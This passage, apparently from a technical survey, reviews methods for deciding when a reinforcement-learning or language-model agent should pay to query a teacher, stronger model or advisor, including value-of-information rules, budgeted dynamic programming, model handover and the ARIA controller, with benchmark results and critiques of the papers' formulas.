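The planner did better on the shorter fork tasks and First-N did better on the longer ones. Fifty episodes of Early Fork require a plan 250 steps long, but the planner still ran the same number of simulations. A longer run also gives First-N more time to benefit from its indiscriminate querying. Schulze and Evans note that their tasks suited First-N because no reward was much noisier than another. Where noise varies widely, some actions need far more queries than others.

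Later work has extended the problem. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can push a button that makes rewards visible but incurs a penalty. The agent has to push the button to learn that the best policy is never to push it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds rewards that the agent can never see. After enough failed attempts to observe them, the agent assumes they have the lowest possible value.

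### A deep Q-learner that can pay a teacher

Dearden and colleagues applied value of information to Q-learning in 1998. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over each action's Q-value instead of a single estimate. As *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) explains, the learner compares what it could gain by learning an action's true value with what it expects to lose by trying it. Suppose the best-looking action is worth 10 and another is worth either 6 or 13, with equal probability. The second action's mean value is 9.5, so trying it loses 0.5 on average. Learning its true value would gain 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, so the learner should try it. The 1.5 is an upper limit on the one-step value, because a single attempt seldom reveals the true value.

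Vandenhof's (2020) master's thesis, *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, adds a teacher to this trade-off. In any state, the agent can take an ordinary action or query the teacher for a fixed penalty. Its algorithm, VOE/Q, builds on deep Q-learning and uses value of information to decide whether to exploit the best-looking action, explore another, or query the teacher. Its decisions therefore account for the query penalty, unlike those of the advice-novelty rule in the previous section.

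Vandenhof tested VOE/Q in a maze and in Freeway, an Atari game in which the player scores only by crossing a busy road. Without a teacher, it did substantially better than many other exploration methods. With a teacher, it again beat the methods it was compared with, and it collected more total reward than reinforcement learning without a teacher. VOE/Q already explored better on its own, so its lead with a teacher does not by itself prove that it asked for help at better moments. *Value of Information-Enhanced Exploration in Bootstrapped DQN* (Plataniotis, Akasiadis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) applies value of information to exploration in a more recent form of deep Q-learning.

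### Predicting what a language model would advise

Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, consider a learner that can pay a language model to suggest its next action. Their controller learns from past answers to predict the probability p(y) of each answer y, including an answer that it cannot parse. For each one it works out the action d(y) that it would then take. It follows a suggestion only if the suggested action passes a test based on upper and lower bounds on the learner's Q-values, and the learner values that action at least as highly as its own choice. The predicted gain is

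Δ = Σ p(y) Q(s, d(y)) − Q(s, a⁰)

where a⁰ is the action the controller would take without asking. It asks if Δ − β is at least the query price c, where β is a margin for error.

Suppose the learner is about to take an action it values at 0.50, but it values another at 0.58. If the adviser has a 50 per cent chance of naming the better action, and the controller would reject any other suggestion, the predicted gain from asking is half the difference, or 0.04. If the controller requires the gain to exceed the penalty for asking by at least 0.01, it asks whenever the penalty is 0.03 or less.

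But this learner could have switched to the better action without asking, since it already valued that action more highly. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that has already evaluated every action learns nothing new about an action's value from a bare suggestion. Their main tests treat the language models' answers as bare suggestions to a learner that evaluates all seven available actions. If an answer affects only the current step, the predicted gain is therefore zero whenever the learner would have taken its highest-valued action anyway. The estimate also leaves out a major benefit of advice to a beginner, which is that it can produce a successful attempt to learn from.

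An answer is worth more if the learner knows how answers relate to the truth and can update its beliefs. In a small synthetic task where Shihab and colleagues supplied that relation, the learner earned 0.46 without asking. With twelve queries, it earned 0.57 when it treated the answers only as suggestions and 0.62 when it also updated its beliefs.

### What the bounds assume

Shihab and colleagues prove a bound on the gains that their controller misses. If the error in Δ never exceeds β, the true gain is at least the price c whenever the controller asks, and below c + 2β whenever it does not. Each decision not to ask therefore misses a net gain of less than 2β. Over a whole run, the controller loses at most 2Σβ compared with an ideal one-step rule that uses the true gain and asks whenever it is at least c.

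The proof requires the margin to cover the error at every opportunity at once, and it applies only until the query budget runs out. In the main tests, this required a margin of about 2.14, which is more than any answer could be worth, so the controller never asked. The version that worked used a margin of about 0.002, to which the proof does not apply. In a check on cases where the predicted gain was positive, a margin of this kind covered the error only 47 per cent of the time, against a target of 90 per cent. Fitting a separate margin to those cases raised coverage to 85 per cent.

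Shihab and colleagues bound the expected number of queries using a quantity Φ, the value that advice could still add. If each query reduces Φ by at least d on average, and Φ does not grow between queries, the expected number of queries is at most Φ₀/d, where Φ₀ is the starting value. For example, suppose Φ₀ is 6, a right answer reduces Φ by 1, and a wrong one reduces it by 0.2. An adviser that is right 75 per cent of the time then reduces Φ by 0.8 per query on average, so the learner asks at most 7.5 times on average. The bound fails if the task changes and advice becomes useful again, or if the adviser keeps repeating a mistake the learner learns nothing from. They do not present the bound as general, because someone first has to find a Φ that meets these conditions.

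Even the ideal one-step rule can do very badly. If the lock from the first section had ten choices, with a reward of 1,000 for a win and a penalty of 1 per query, one answer would raise an untrained agent's chance of winning from 1 in 59,049 to 1 in 19,683. The expected gain is 0.03, so the rule never asks. An agent that asked at all ten choices would earn 990. Learning widens the gap, because the rule also ignores the future wins that a learner can gain by remembering an early answer. A one-step rule can also ask too soon, using the last query in a budget on a small gain just before a large one.

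Other methods have the same weakness. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a robot that asks a person to choose between two actions when the value of information exceeds a threshold. The paper calls its estimate of this value "pessimistically myopic" because it assumes the robot will ask nothing more in that attempt.

### Results with real and simulated advisers

Shihab and colleagues used real language models only in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions. The advisers were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In the two main tasks, the agent has to go to a named object. The table gives average returns over 60 episodes and 20 training runs with the smaller adviser, and the total number of queries:

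| | GoToObj return | Queries | GoToLocal return | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always asks | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Asks when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Predicted gain, no margin | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| Predicted gain, small margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Asking constantly hurt performance because the adviser's poor suggestions replaced the actions of a learner that was improving. The small-margin controller outperformed never asking by 0.029 ± 0.016 in GoToObj, and by about the same amount with the larger adviser. In GoToLocal, the controller asked 59 times but made no measurable difference.

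The improvement in GoToObj probably came from how often the controller asked rather than when it asked. Shihab and colleagues compared the controller with a schedule that made the same number of queries as early as possible, and found no measurable difference in either task with either adviser. The controller had a clear advantage over the same number of randomly timed queries only in GoToObj with the smaller adviser. In a longer GoToObj run, its lead over never asking had shrunk to 0.016 ± 0.022 by episode 500. Early advising was also hard to beat in the previous section.

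The query price controlled how often the learner asked. In GoToObj, queries fell from 4.2 per episode at a price of zero to 0.6 at 0.01 and none at 0.05. Unlike the Q-learner in Lunar Lander, this learner did not ask constantly when queries were free, because the controller computes an expected gain of zero for an answer that it would reject or that would change nothing.

An earlier set of BabyAI runs includes a rule labelled VOE/Q, which did much worse than never asking. Under that rule, the learner simply asks when its value estimates disagree enough, so the rule's score is not evidence about Vandenhof's algorithm.

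Timing did matter with simulated advisers. Shihab and colleagues could calculate the true value of each query in a lock task with eight states and four actions. There, the controller asked only 0.12 times per episode on average, but closed 47 per cent of the performance gap between never asking and always following a perfect adviser. In a larger grid world that the learner could already handle alone, the controller made 90 queries and gained nothing.

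Shihab and colleagues also plan tests with simulated advisers in two more environments, the household tasks of ALFWorld and the survival game Crafter, but report no results for them. In one trial, the goal moved halfway through training, but the learners had almost no queries left by then, so the trial could not show which of them would have asked again at the right time. The researchers describe a version that reserves queries for after the move, but they have not run it.

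## Requesting help from a stronger model under a budget by dynamic programming

One-step estimates don't capture benefits that appear only after several requests for help. An agent that knows how its state changes with and without help can instead plan over the whole task. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a small language model that does household tasks described in text.

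The tasks come from the benchmark *Situated Instruction Following* (2024). The agent moves between rooms, explores them and carries objects to people or places. In the easier task, pick-and-place, the object it needs stays in one place. In the harder task, someone moves the object after the agent has explored the house and gives only a hint about where it is. For example, a person might say they took the cup with them to wash their face, in a house with several bathrooms.

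The small model is a LLaMA with 3 billion parameters. At each step, another language model, the helper, decides whether the small model acts alone or calls an oracle. One oracle is a "more powerful" model, here a second 3-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on ideal solutions. The other is a search procedure that generates up to five candidate actions and picks the best according to a scoring model. The only rewards are 1 for success at the end of the task and −r for each oracle call.

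### Why asking when success looks unlikely fails

Min and colleagues first trained a process reward model, which predicts the probability p(s) that the small model will succeed from state s. On the harder task, with GPT-4o-mini as the small model, it predicted the final outcome correctly 90 per cent of the time and predicted success for every attempt that succeeded. An obvious query policy is therefore to call the oracle whenever p(s) falls below a threshold.

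This often fails when the agent can ask at every step. A call lifts p(s) above the threshold, so control returns to the small model at once. The small model's next actions lower p(s) again, and the helper makes another call. In one run that Min and colleagues plot, this alternation kept the agent in states with a low chance of success, while with randomly timed calls the agent completed the same task in ten steps.

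A small example shows how random calls can do better. Suppose the agent is in a kitchen and has to reach a back room through a corridor. Each call moves it one stage forward. Alone, it never leaves the kitchen, and from the corridor it reaches the back room one time in five and otherwise wanders back to the kitchen. Its unaided chance of success is thus 0 in the kitchen and 0.2 in the corridor. If the threshold is 0.1, the agent asks in the kitchen but never in the corridor. With eight moves allowed, the rules compare as follows:

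| Rule | Success | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 0 |
| Ask when predicted success is below 0.1 | 59% | 3.0 |
| Ask at a random half of moves | 86% | 2.2 |
| Ask in both places | 100% | 2.0 |

The predictions are perfect here, so better forecasting would not help. Random calls do better because two of them sometimes come in a row. A threshold above 0.2 would solve this task, but it would also trigger calls in every other state with a chance that low, including states where help changes nothing.

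The measured harm varies by setup. With GPT-4o-mini acting and GPT-4o as the oracle, the threshold rule solved 30 per cent of the harder tasks with 0.9 calls per task, while random timing solved 48 per cent with 1.2. With the small LLaMA and its stronger counterpart, the gap was only two tasks out of 40. When GPT-4o-mini used the search procedure, one threshold setting solved 50 per cent with 2.5 calls per task, while random timing solved about 33 per cent with 3.9.

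### Splitting value into success and calls

To plan ahead, the helper needs the value of each state, including the calls it will make later. The total reward is 1 for success minus r for every call, so its expected value splits into two parts:

V(s) = S(s) − r M(s)

S(s) is the expected success from state s onward and M(s) is the expected number of calls, both discounted by γ per step. Let P_ask(s′|s) be the probability that the next state is s′ if the helper asks. Then asking gives

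S_ask = γ Σ P_ask(s′|s) S(s′)

M_ask = 1 + γ Σ P_ask(s′|s) M(s′)

The formulas for S_act and M_act are the same, except that they use the probabilities for acting alone and leave out the 1 for the present call. Asking is better when S_ask − r M_ask exceeds S_act − r M_act, which rearranges to

S_ask − S_act > r (M_ask − M_act)

Requesting help is therefore the right choice when the resulting increase in success exceeds r times the resulting change in the number of calls. That change includes the effect on all later calls, so it can be well above one, or negative.

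Asking for help in the corridor reduces the expected number of calls. Suppose each call carries a penalty of r = 0.3, and ignore discounting and the limit on moves. From the kitchen, two calls guarantee success, for a value of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so an agent that falls back to the kitchen should ask again. From the corridor, one call guarantees success, for a value of 0.70. Acting alone in the corridor finishes the task one time in five and otherwise leads back to the kitchen, where the agent needs two more calls. Success is still certain in the end, but it takes 1.6 calls on average, for a value of 0.52. Asking now therefore saves 0.6 calls on average without changing the chance of success. A rule that counted only the present call would include the 0.3 penalty but not this saving, so the agent would not ask.

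Asking in the corridor is still the right choice at any price below 0.8 per call. If the price is above 0.5, an agent that fell back to the kitchen would give up, because two calls would cost more than success is worth. At those prices, asking in the corridor adds 0.8 to the chance of success for one call.

### The threshold printed in the paper

Min and colleagues make the same split of V, but their algorithm uses a different test. In the notation above, the helper asks if

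r < (p_ask − p_act) / (p_ask M_ask − p_act M_act)

where p_ask and p_act are the probabilities of success after asking and after acting alone. The test multiplies each number of calls by a success probability. These weights do not follow from the split, because the agent pays for its calls whether or not it succeeds.

The weights change how calls are ranked. Suppose one call would raise the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 and another would raise it from 0.5 to 0.9, with no later calls in either case. By the derived rule, they are worth at most 0.1 and 0.4. The weighted test accepts the first at any price up to 0.1/0.1 = 1, but the second only up to 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. At prices between 0.44 and 1, it therefore keeps the first call and drops the second, which is more valuable. Searching for another r cannot fix this, because the test ranks the two calls in the wrong order.

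Dividing by the extra calls is also a problem, because dividing by a negative number reverses an inequality. In the corridor at a price of 0.3, success is certain either way, so the fraction is 0 divided by −0.6. The price is not below zero, so under the printed test the agent acts alone, which brings back the alternation. The algorithm also rules out help whenever the divisor is close to zero, even though a call that raises the chance of success without adding calls is worth making at any price. Elsewhere Min and colleagues write the condition without the division, which at least handles the sign correctly.

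How often these errors matter depends on the success predictions. The algorithm takes p_ask and p_act from trained predictors and doesn't update them as it revises the expected calls. The definition doesn't specify whether the small model may get more help later. If p_act is calculated without later help, it is 0.2 in the corridor. The fraction is then 0.8/0.68, or about 1.2, and the test gives the correct result, which is to ask.

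The paper's convergence proof relies on the procedure being equivalent to value iteration, the standard method of recomputing each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. This is true of the derived rule but not the weighted one. Running ordinary value iteration on the same data would avoid the problem without any new calls, but would lose the predictors' estimates for states that few runs reached.

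### Collecting transitions once

The method has three phases. In the first, Min and colleagues ran the small model on the training tasks and called the stronger model at random. They ran each task 21 times, three times at each of seven call probabilities from 0 to 1. They then estimated transition probabilities by counting how often each state led to each next state, with and without help.

This phase uses most of the calls. If training episodes resemble the test episodes, 21 runs on each of 1,000 tasks require roughly 90,000 calls. The finished helper makes about seven fewer calls per task than it would by asking constantly, so it would take about 13,000 tasks to save as many calls as this phase uses. That is acceptable when the oracle is a small model, but not when it is a person.

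### Searching for the price that meets a budget

In the second phase, a computer solves the table of states for one value of r, finds the expected number of calls from the starting state, and adjusts r until that number fits the budget. Each solution takes minutes on an ordinary processor and needs no new calls. A designer who trained the query policy by deep reinforcement learning would have to retrain it for each value of r.

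This is the Lagrange method from the first section, with r as the multiplier. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) uses the same kind of search for a communication problem.

The search can proceed by repeated halving because a higher price never increases the expected calls of an optimal policy. Suppose the best policy at price r₁ has success S₁ and calls M₁, and the best policy at a higher price r₂ has S₂ and M₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own price:

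S₁ − r₁M₁ ≥ S₂ − r₁M₂

S₂ − r₂M₂ ≥ S₁ − r₂M₁

Adding the two lines and simplifying gives (r₂ − r₁)(M₁ − M₂) ≥ 0, so M₁ is at least M₂. This argument holds for exact optimal policies, which the weighted test doesn't guarantee. In one set of results on the training tasks, the expected number of calls was 0.49 at the high penalty per call and 0.43 at the middle one. Exact solutions could not produce more expected calls at the higher penalty from the same starting states.

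Even an exact search may miss the budget, because the expected number of calls can jump as the price changes, as it did in the lock example from the first section. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites a general result that solves this: with a single limit, some random mixture of two fixed policies is optimal. If one policy makes 1.4 calls on average and the other makes 0.6, choosing between them by a coin toss at the start of each task gives an average of exactly 1.

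### Training the helper

The table covers only states that the agent reached during data collection, so in the third phase Min and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to reproduce the table's decisions and generalise to new tasks.

The helper's performance depended on which decisions it learned from. One version learned from every state in the table, and another learned only from the states along the planned route through each task. On training tasks where the planned route ran into a state missing from the table, the first version succeeded 49 per cent of the time with 0.8 calls at the middle price. The second, which had no examples of what to do after leaving a planned route, succeeded 29 per cent of the time with 3.4 calls.

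### Results on the harder task

The table shows the results with the stronger model as the oracle. The percentage after each random or threshold rule is the share of steps it was set to select.

| Rule | Success | Calls per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 30.0% | 0 | 12.3 |
| Random, 10% | 47.5% | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Random, 30% | 50.0% | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Threshold, 10% | 42.5% | 1.0 | 11.8 |
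| Threshold, 30% | 42.5% | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| Planned, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Planned, middle price | 62.5% | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| Planned, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| Always ask | 67.5% | 7.8 | 7.8 |

At the middle price, one call per task recovered 87 per cent of the gain from constant asking, with about an eighth of the calls. But there were only 40 test tasks, so each success rate has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The helper solved six more tasks than random timing (15 points) and eight more than the threshold rule (20 points). If the results were independent, the standard error of either difference would be about 11 points. All the rules faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more precise. The evidence for the 32.5-point improvement over never asking is much stronger than the evidence that planned timing beats random timing.

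The pick-and-place results support the method to a similar degree. The helper solved 60 per cent of tasks with 1.6 calls. Asking constantly solved the same share with 4.6 calls, and asking at random times solved 50 per cent with 1.5 calls.

Planning when to ask hardly mattered when the oracle was the search procedure. On the harder task, using 1.4 calls, the helper solved 45 per cent and random timing solved 43 per cent, a difference of one task. Giving the helper both oracles didn't help either. Its best result was 48 per cent with 2.6 calls in total, below the 62.5 per cent it reached with one call to the stronger model. Min and colleagues suspect that the two oracles' strategies conflicted.

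The table of states also underestimated how often the helper would ask at the middle and low prices. It predicted 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1 calls at the high, middle and low prices, but the helper made 0.4, 1.0 and 2.2. A designer who chose the low price based on these predictions would have used twice the budget. Discounting may account for some of the gap, because the predictions give later calls less weight, and with γ at 0.9 a call at the eighth step counts as less than half a call. New states in the test tasks may account for the rest.

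### Unfamiliar states after help

More calls did not always raise the success rate. Min and colleagues explain that frequent help puts the small model in states unlike those in its training data, where it produces invalid actions. They attribute about 75 per cent of the failures at "r high" to this, compared with 15 per cent at the middle setting and under 5 per cent at "r low".

The labels in that passage seem to be reversed. A high penalty on calls should discourage them, and in the results the high-penalty helper made only 0.4 calls per task, too few to count as frequent help. In the same passage, "r high" does best on the training tasks, but the results for those tasks show the lowest success rate at the high penalty, 46 per cent, and the highest at the low penalty, 60 per cent. If the labels are swapped, invalid actions caused about 12 of the 16 failures at the low penalty and only about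 2 of the 15 at the middle one. Without invalid actions, the helper that asked more often might have done considerably better.

The problem may be specific to a small model with narrow training. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one model takes over another's unfinished work on real software bugs. Cheaper models benefited from continuing a stronger model's work. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 66 per cent of tasks after taking over from Opus 4.7, compared with 55 per cent alone, and the cheaper of two GPT-5.6 models improved from 64 to 81 per cent.

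Switching from the cheaper model to the stronger one worked less well. When the stronger model was given the cheaper one's full history, it recovered less than half of the difference in success between them. For the Claude pair, this also cost $1.61 per task, more than twice the $0.72 cost of using the stronger model from the start. A late call can thus be less useful and more expensive than an early one, and a fixed price per call does not account for this.

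### Handing over for good

If the stronger model keeps control after the first call, the two models cannot alternate, and the derived rule reduces to a threshold. Let q be the stronger model's chance of success and p the small model's. Handing over raises the chance of success by q − p and incurs the penalty r once, so handing over is right when p is below q − r. This may be why predicted success works for deciding whether to abandon or hand over a whole task but not for choosing single steps.

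*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves a more general version for an agent that receives new evidence at each step about whether it will succeed. The best policy is still a threshold on predicted success, but the threshold changes over time because waiting can reveal whether help is needed. The proof assumes that q doesn't depend on what the small model has already done, but Ganz and colleagues' results contradict this for coding. The proof also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the eventual outcome.

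Permanently handing a task to the stronger model uses more calls than asking for brief help. In Min and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, calling GPT-4o for single steps at random solved 48 per cent of tasks with an average of 1.2 calls, while handing over whole tasks that the predictor judged difficult solved 45 per cent with an average of 4.1.

In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) found the opposite on ALFWorld's household tasks. A learned one-way handover from a 9-billion-parameter model to a 27-billion-parameter model solved 61 of 134 tasks, while step-by-step calls to the larger model solved 42 at about the same cost. The smaller model solved only 17 tasks alone, so it could probably make little use of a single good step. Lei and Huang acknowledge that their method cannot use the larger model briefly and then return to the smaller one.

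In *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the small model judges at each step whether it is making progress, and the large model takes over for a limited period when it is not. Each consecutive report of no progress lengthens the next takeover by two steps, up to a maximum, partly to reduce switching between the models. On a Chinese web-research test, the method reached 33.9 per cent accuracy, close to the large model's 34.6, and ran 1.36 times as fast.

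Step-by-step thresholds can also work if they are applied to something other than the chance of eventual success. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model defers a step to a stronger one when the probabilities it gives to the words of its next action show too much uncertainty. With an 80-billion-parameter model deferring to GPT-5.2, success in ALFWorld rose from 68 to 81 per cent, about level with GPT-5.2 alone. Deferring at random reached 77 per cent, so most of the gain came from having any help at all. Piatrashyn and colleagues note that each call changes the small model's later uncertainty, so the number of calls drifts from the target set beforehand.

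### Planning compared with reinforcement learning

*TRIM* (Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares a threshold, reinforcement learning and planning as ways to make the same decision. A small model writes a mathematical solution step by step, and a query policy decides whether to have Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the latest step. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, minus λ for every token (piece of text) Claude generates. Longer rewrites therefore reduce the reward more, unlike in the household tasks.

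The planner treats a solution as being in one of three conditions: correct so far, beyond repair, or wrong only in its latest step. Help is most valuable when only the latest step is wrong. A threshold on that step's score does not distinguish a first mistake from another bad step in a solution that is already beyond repair. The planner cannot observe the condition directly, so it estimates the condition from a process reward model's noisy scores. It can compute a new policy for another λ in under a minute.

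The table shows how many tokens the large model generates when each method closes 50 or 95 per cent of the accuracy gap between the models, as a percentage of the tokens the large model would generate alone. MATH-500 and AIME are sets of competition problems, and AIME is harder.

| | MATH-500, half | MATH-500, 95% | AIME, half | AIME, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 9.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 42.9 |
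| Reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 38.0 |
| Planning | 6.3 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 28.2 |

Both methods that look ahead needed fewer tokens than the threshold in every case. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that planning is better for small budgets, where sparse rewards hamper reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning catches up when the budget is larger. The MATH-500 results fit this conclusion, but on AIME, reinforcement learning needed fewer tokens to close half the gap and planning needed fewer to close 95 per cent of it. Planning also needs a model of how steps succeed and fail, which Kapoor and colleagues built partly from solutions with every step marked right or wrong.

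## Learning from final outcomes when a software agent should consult an advisor

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller, ARIA, to decide when a software agent should consult a stronger model. ARIA learns from records of where the agent asked in each run and whether the run succeeded, without the model of the task that planning requires. Its table has only 24 states, so a reader can inspect every decision it has learned.

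### An advisor that never takes over

The arrangement comes from commercial practice. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) describes pairing a cheap executor model with a stronger advisor model. The executor does the whole task and calls the advisor when it meets a decision it cannot resolve. The advisor reads the work so far and replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It uses no tools and writes nothing for the user, so its advice is short, typically 400 to 700 tokens.

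Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.2 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor, and 19.7 per cent alone. With an advisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher on a set of coding problems than it did alone, and cost 11.9 per cent less per task. However, Sonnet used extra reasoning only when it worked alone, so the advisor may not account for the whole saving.

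In Anthropic's version, the executor decides when to ask for advice. Sowietzki and colleagues distrust this because language models are poor at locating their own errors and their stated confidence is unreliable. ARIA therefore leaves the decision to a query policy outside the executor. In the experiments, the executor was Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. Neither model changes during training, so advice helps only with the current task, and only the query policy improves from one task to the next.

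### Three decision points and 24 states

The agent runs on Magentic-One, a framework in which a language model called the orchestrator directs the work one instruction at a time. ARIA chooses between calling the advisor and staying silent at three kinds of decision point:

- Before the executor's next instruction, to which the orchestrator adds any advice.
- When progress stalls, before the orchestrator makes a new plan.
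- Just before the agent delivers its final answer. If the advisor judges the work to be off track, the agent gets another round of revision.

The agent can make at most four calls per task. ARIA bases each choice on three facts:

- **Progress.** The first decision point counts as "frame", the next two as "explore" and later ones as "reason". The point before delivery is always "deliver".
- **Evidence.** The latest executed step either produced a recognised error or ran cleanly, or nothing has run yet.
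- **Earlier advice.** The agent either has or has not already consulted the advisor on this task.

Four stages, three kinds of evidence and two histories make 24 states, although some cannot occur. For example, the agent cannot have had advice before the first decision point. The work can be wrong even in a clean state, because a wrong fix can run without an error. The state also leaves out how many calls remain, so ARIA cannot decide to save its last call for delivery.

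### Crediting each decision with the final outcome

After a task ends, ARIA gives each decision t this credit:

G_t = Y − κ N_t

Here Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, N_t is the number of calls made at decision t or later, and κ is the penalty for each call. N_t excludes earlier calls because the decision at t could not have prevented them.

Sowietzki and colleagues derive the price from measured costs. They set κ = λc̄/Δ, where c̄ is the average cost of a call, Δ is the average amount an agent spends per task if it asks at every decision point, and the designer chooses λ. For the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, c̄ was 4.9 cents and Δ was 16.6 cents. At the default λ of 0.10, κ is about 0.0295, so a solved task is worth $1.66 of advice. A call that does not affect later calls is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by about 3 percentage points.

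ARIA's Q-value for asking in a state is the average credit from every time it asked there, and it calculates the value of staying silent in the same way. This method, called Monte Carlo control, learns from complete outcomes. During training ARIA is epsilon-greedy, which means it chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the option with the higher value. ε falls from 0.40 to 0.10 over the first 110 runs. A random choice is equally likely to be either option, so ARIA has a 20 per cent chance of taking the lower-valued one at first and a 5 per cent chance later. In tests ARIA always takes the option with the higher value, and stays silent if the two are equal.

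Consider a short coding task with four decision points and two calls:

| State | Choice | Calls from here on | Credit if the task succeeds | Credit if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, nothing run, no advice yet | Silent | 2 | 0.941 | −0.059 |
| Explore, clean, no advice yet | Ask | 2 | 0.941 | −0.059 |
| Explore, error, earlier advice | Silent | 1 | 0.971 | −0.029 |
| Deliver, clean, earlier advice | Ask | 1 | 0.971 | −0.029 |

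Suppose ARIA has asked nine times in the last of these states, with an average credit of 0.40, while not asking has averaged 0.43. If the task succeeds, the average for asking rises by a tenth of the difference, to 0.40 + (0.971 − 0.40)/10, or about 0.46, so ARIA will then favor asking. If the task fails, the average drops to about 0.36. A single outcome moves this estimate by more than the penalty for asking.

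In the three-choice lock from the first section, Monte Carlo control would credit all three choices after one win, whereas one-step Q-learning needed three wins. Monte Carlo control also works better with coarse states. A one-step update assigns the same value to every clean delivery state, even though some contain a correct fix and others a wrong one, while Monte Carlo credit depends on what happened in that run. This makes the credit noisier, because it also reflects luck and random choices later in the run. ARIA's averages also give the earliest runs, in which choices were more random, as much weight as the latest.

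ARIA does not discount, because Sowietzki and colleagues wanted to avoid the bias against early questions described in the first section.

### Success and cost on three benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has a range of command-line tasks, such as data analysis and system administration. The part of τ²-bench used here has customer-service conversations for a telecoms company. The test sets had 50, 50 and 40 tasks respectively, and each method attempted every task three times. The fixed rule in the table, based on Anthropic's recommendations, is to call the advisor near the beginning, near the end and when progress stalls. Costs are for one pass through the test set.

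| | SWE-bench | Cost | Terminal-Bench | Cost | τ²-bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0% | $11.48 | 21.3% | $9.76 | 72.5% | $5.07 |
| Random timing | 28.0% | $17.33 | 30.7% | $22.25 | 85.8% | $8.24 |
| Orchestrator decides | 29.3% | $15.77 | 30.0% | $18.47 | 87.5% | $6.16 |
| Always asks, up to four calls | 34.0% | $21.39 | 35.3% | $27.94 | 87.5% | $9.01 |
| Fixed rule | 41.3% | $21.50 | 34.7% | $27.47 | 83.3% | $7.13 |
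| ARIA | 48.0% | $22.09 | 34.7% | $24.93 | 93.3% | $7.77 |
| Advisor alone | 62.0% | $45.90 | 51.3% | $60.99 | 98.3% | $22.50 |

On SWE-bench, ARIA closed 68 per cent of the gap between the two models at 48 per cent of the cost of using the advisor alone. It closed 44 per cent of the gap on Terminal-Bench at 41 per cent of the cost, and 81 per cent on τ²-bench at 35 per cent of the cost. Matching ARIA's success on SWE-bench by giving a random share of tasks to the stronger model would cost about $35, or $12.86 more than ARIA.

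ARIA's spending on SWE-bench is also consistent with its price setting of $1.66 per solved task. It solved 15 more tasks per pass than the executor alone for an extra $10.61, or 71 cents per additional task, which is below that price. Using the advisor for everything would solve another 7 tasks at $3.40 each, which is above it.

Choosing a model for the whole task worked less well. RouteLLM, which picks a model before work begins, solved 30 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks for $25.03. AutoMix lets the cheaper model finish the task and check its own answer, then reruns the task with the stronger model if the answer looks doubtful. It solved 52 per cent but cost $59.68, more than using the advisor alone.

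On Terminal-Bench, ARIA only tied with the fixed rule, but at 9 per cent lower cost. Each succeeded in 12 attempts where the other failed. Sowietzki and colleagues suggest that learning when to consult the advisor helps most when similar decisions recur from task to task, which happens less often in such a varied benchmark.

### Timing and the number of calls

The random rule tests whether the timing of advice matters or only the amount. It calls the advisor at each decision point with a fixed probability, set so that it makes about as many calls as ARIA. On SWE-bench it made 2.53 calls per task, compared with 2.78 for ARIA, but solved 28 per cent of tasks, compared with 48 per cent for ARIA. If the 150 attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.5 points, so the 20-point gap is strong evidence that timing matters. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The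 gap was 4 points on Terminal-Bench and 7.5 points on τ²-bench, but on τ²-bench the random rule made 12 per cent fewer calls.

On SWE-bench, good timing may largely mean saving a call for delivery. ARIA reached between five and six decision points per task, so an agent that asks at every point will often have used its four calls before the last point. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised that agent's limit from four calls to ten, its success rate rose from 34.0 to 54.7 per cent, well above ARIA's. It cost $27.81 and made nearly twice as many calls as ARIA. Each additional solved task cost about $1.71, close to the value of $1.66 implied by ARIA's price. On this benchmark, learned timing is therefore mainly useful when something other than the price limits the number of calls. But with the limit at ten, the agent that always asks gained only 4 points on Terminal-Bench and solved fewer tasks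 on τ²-bench.

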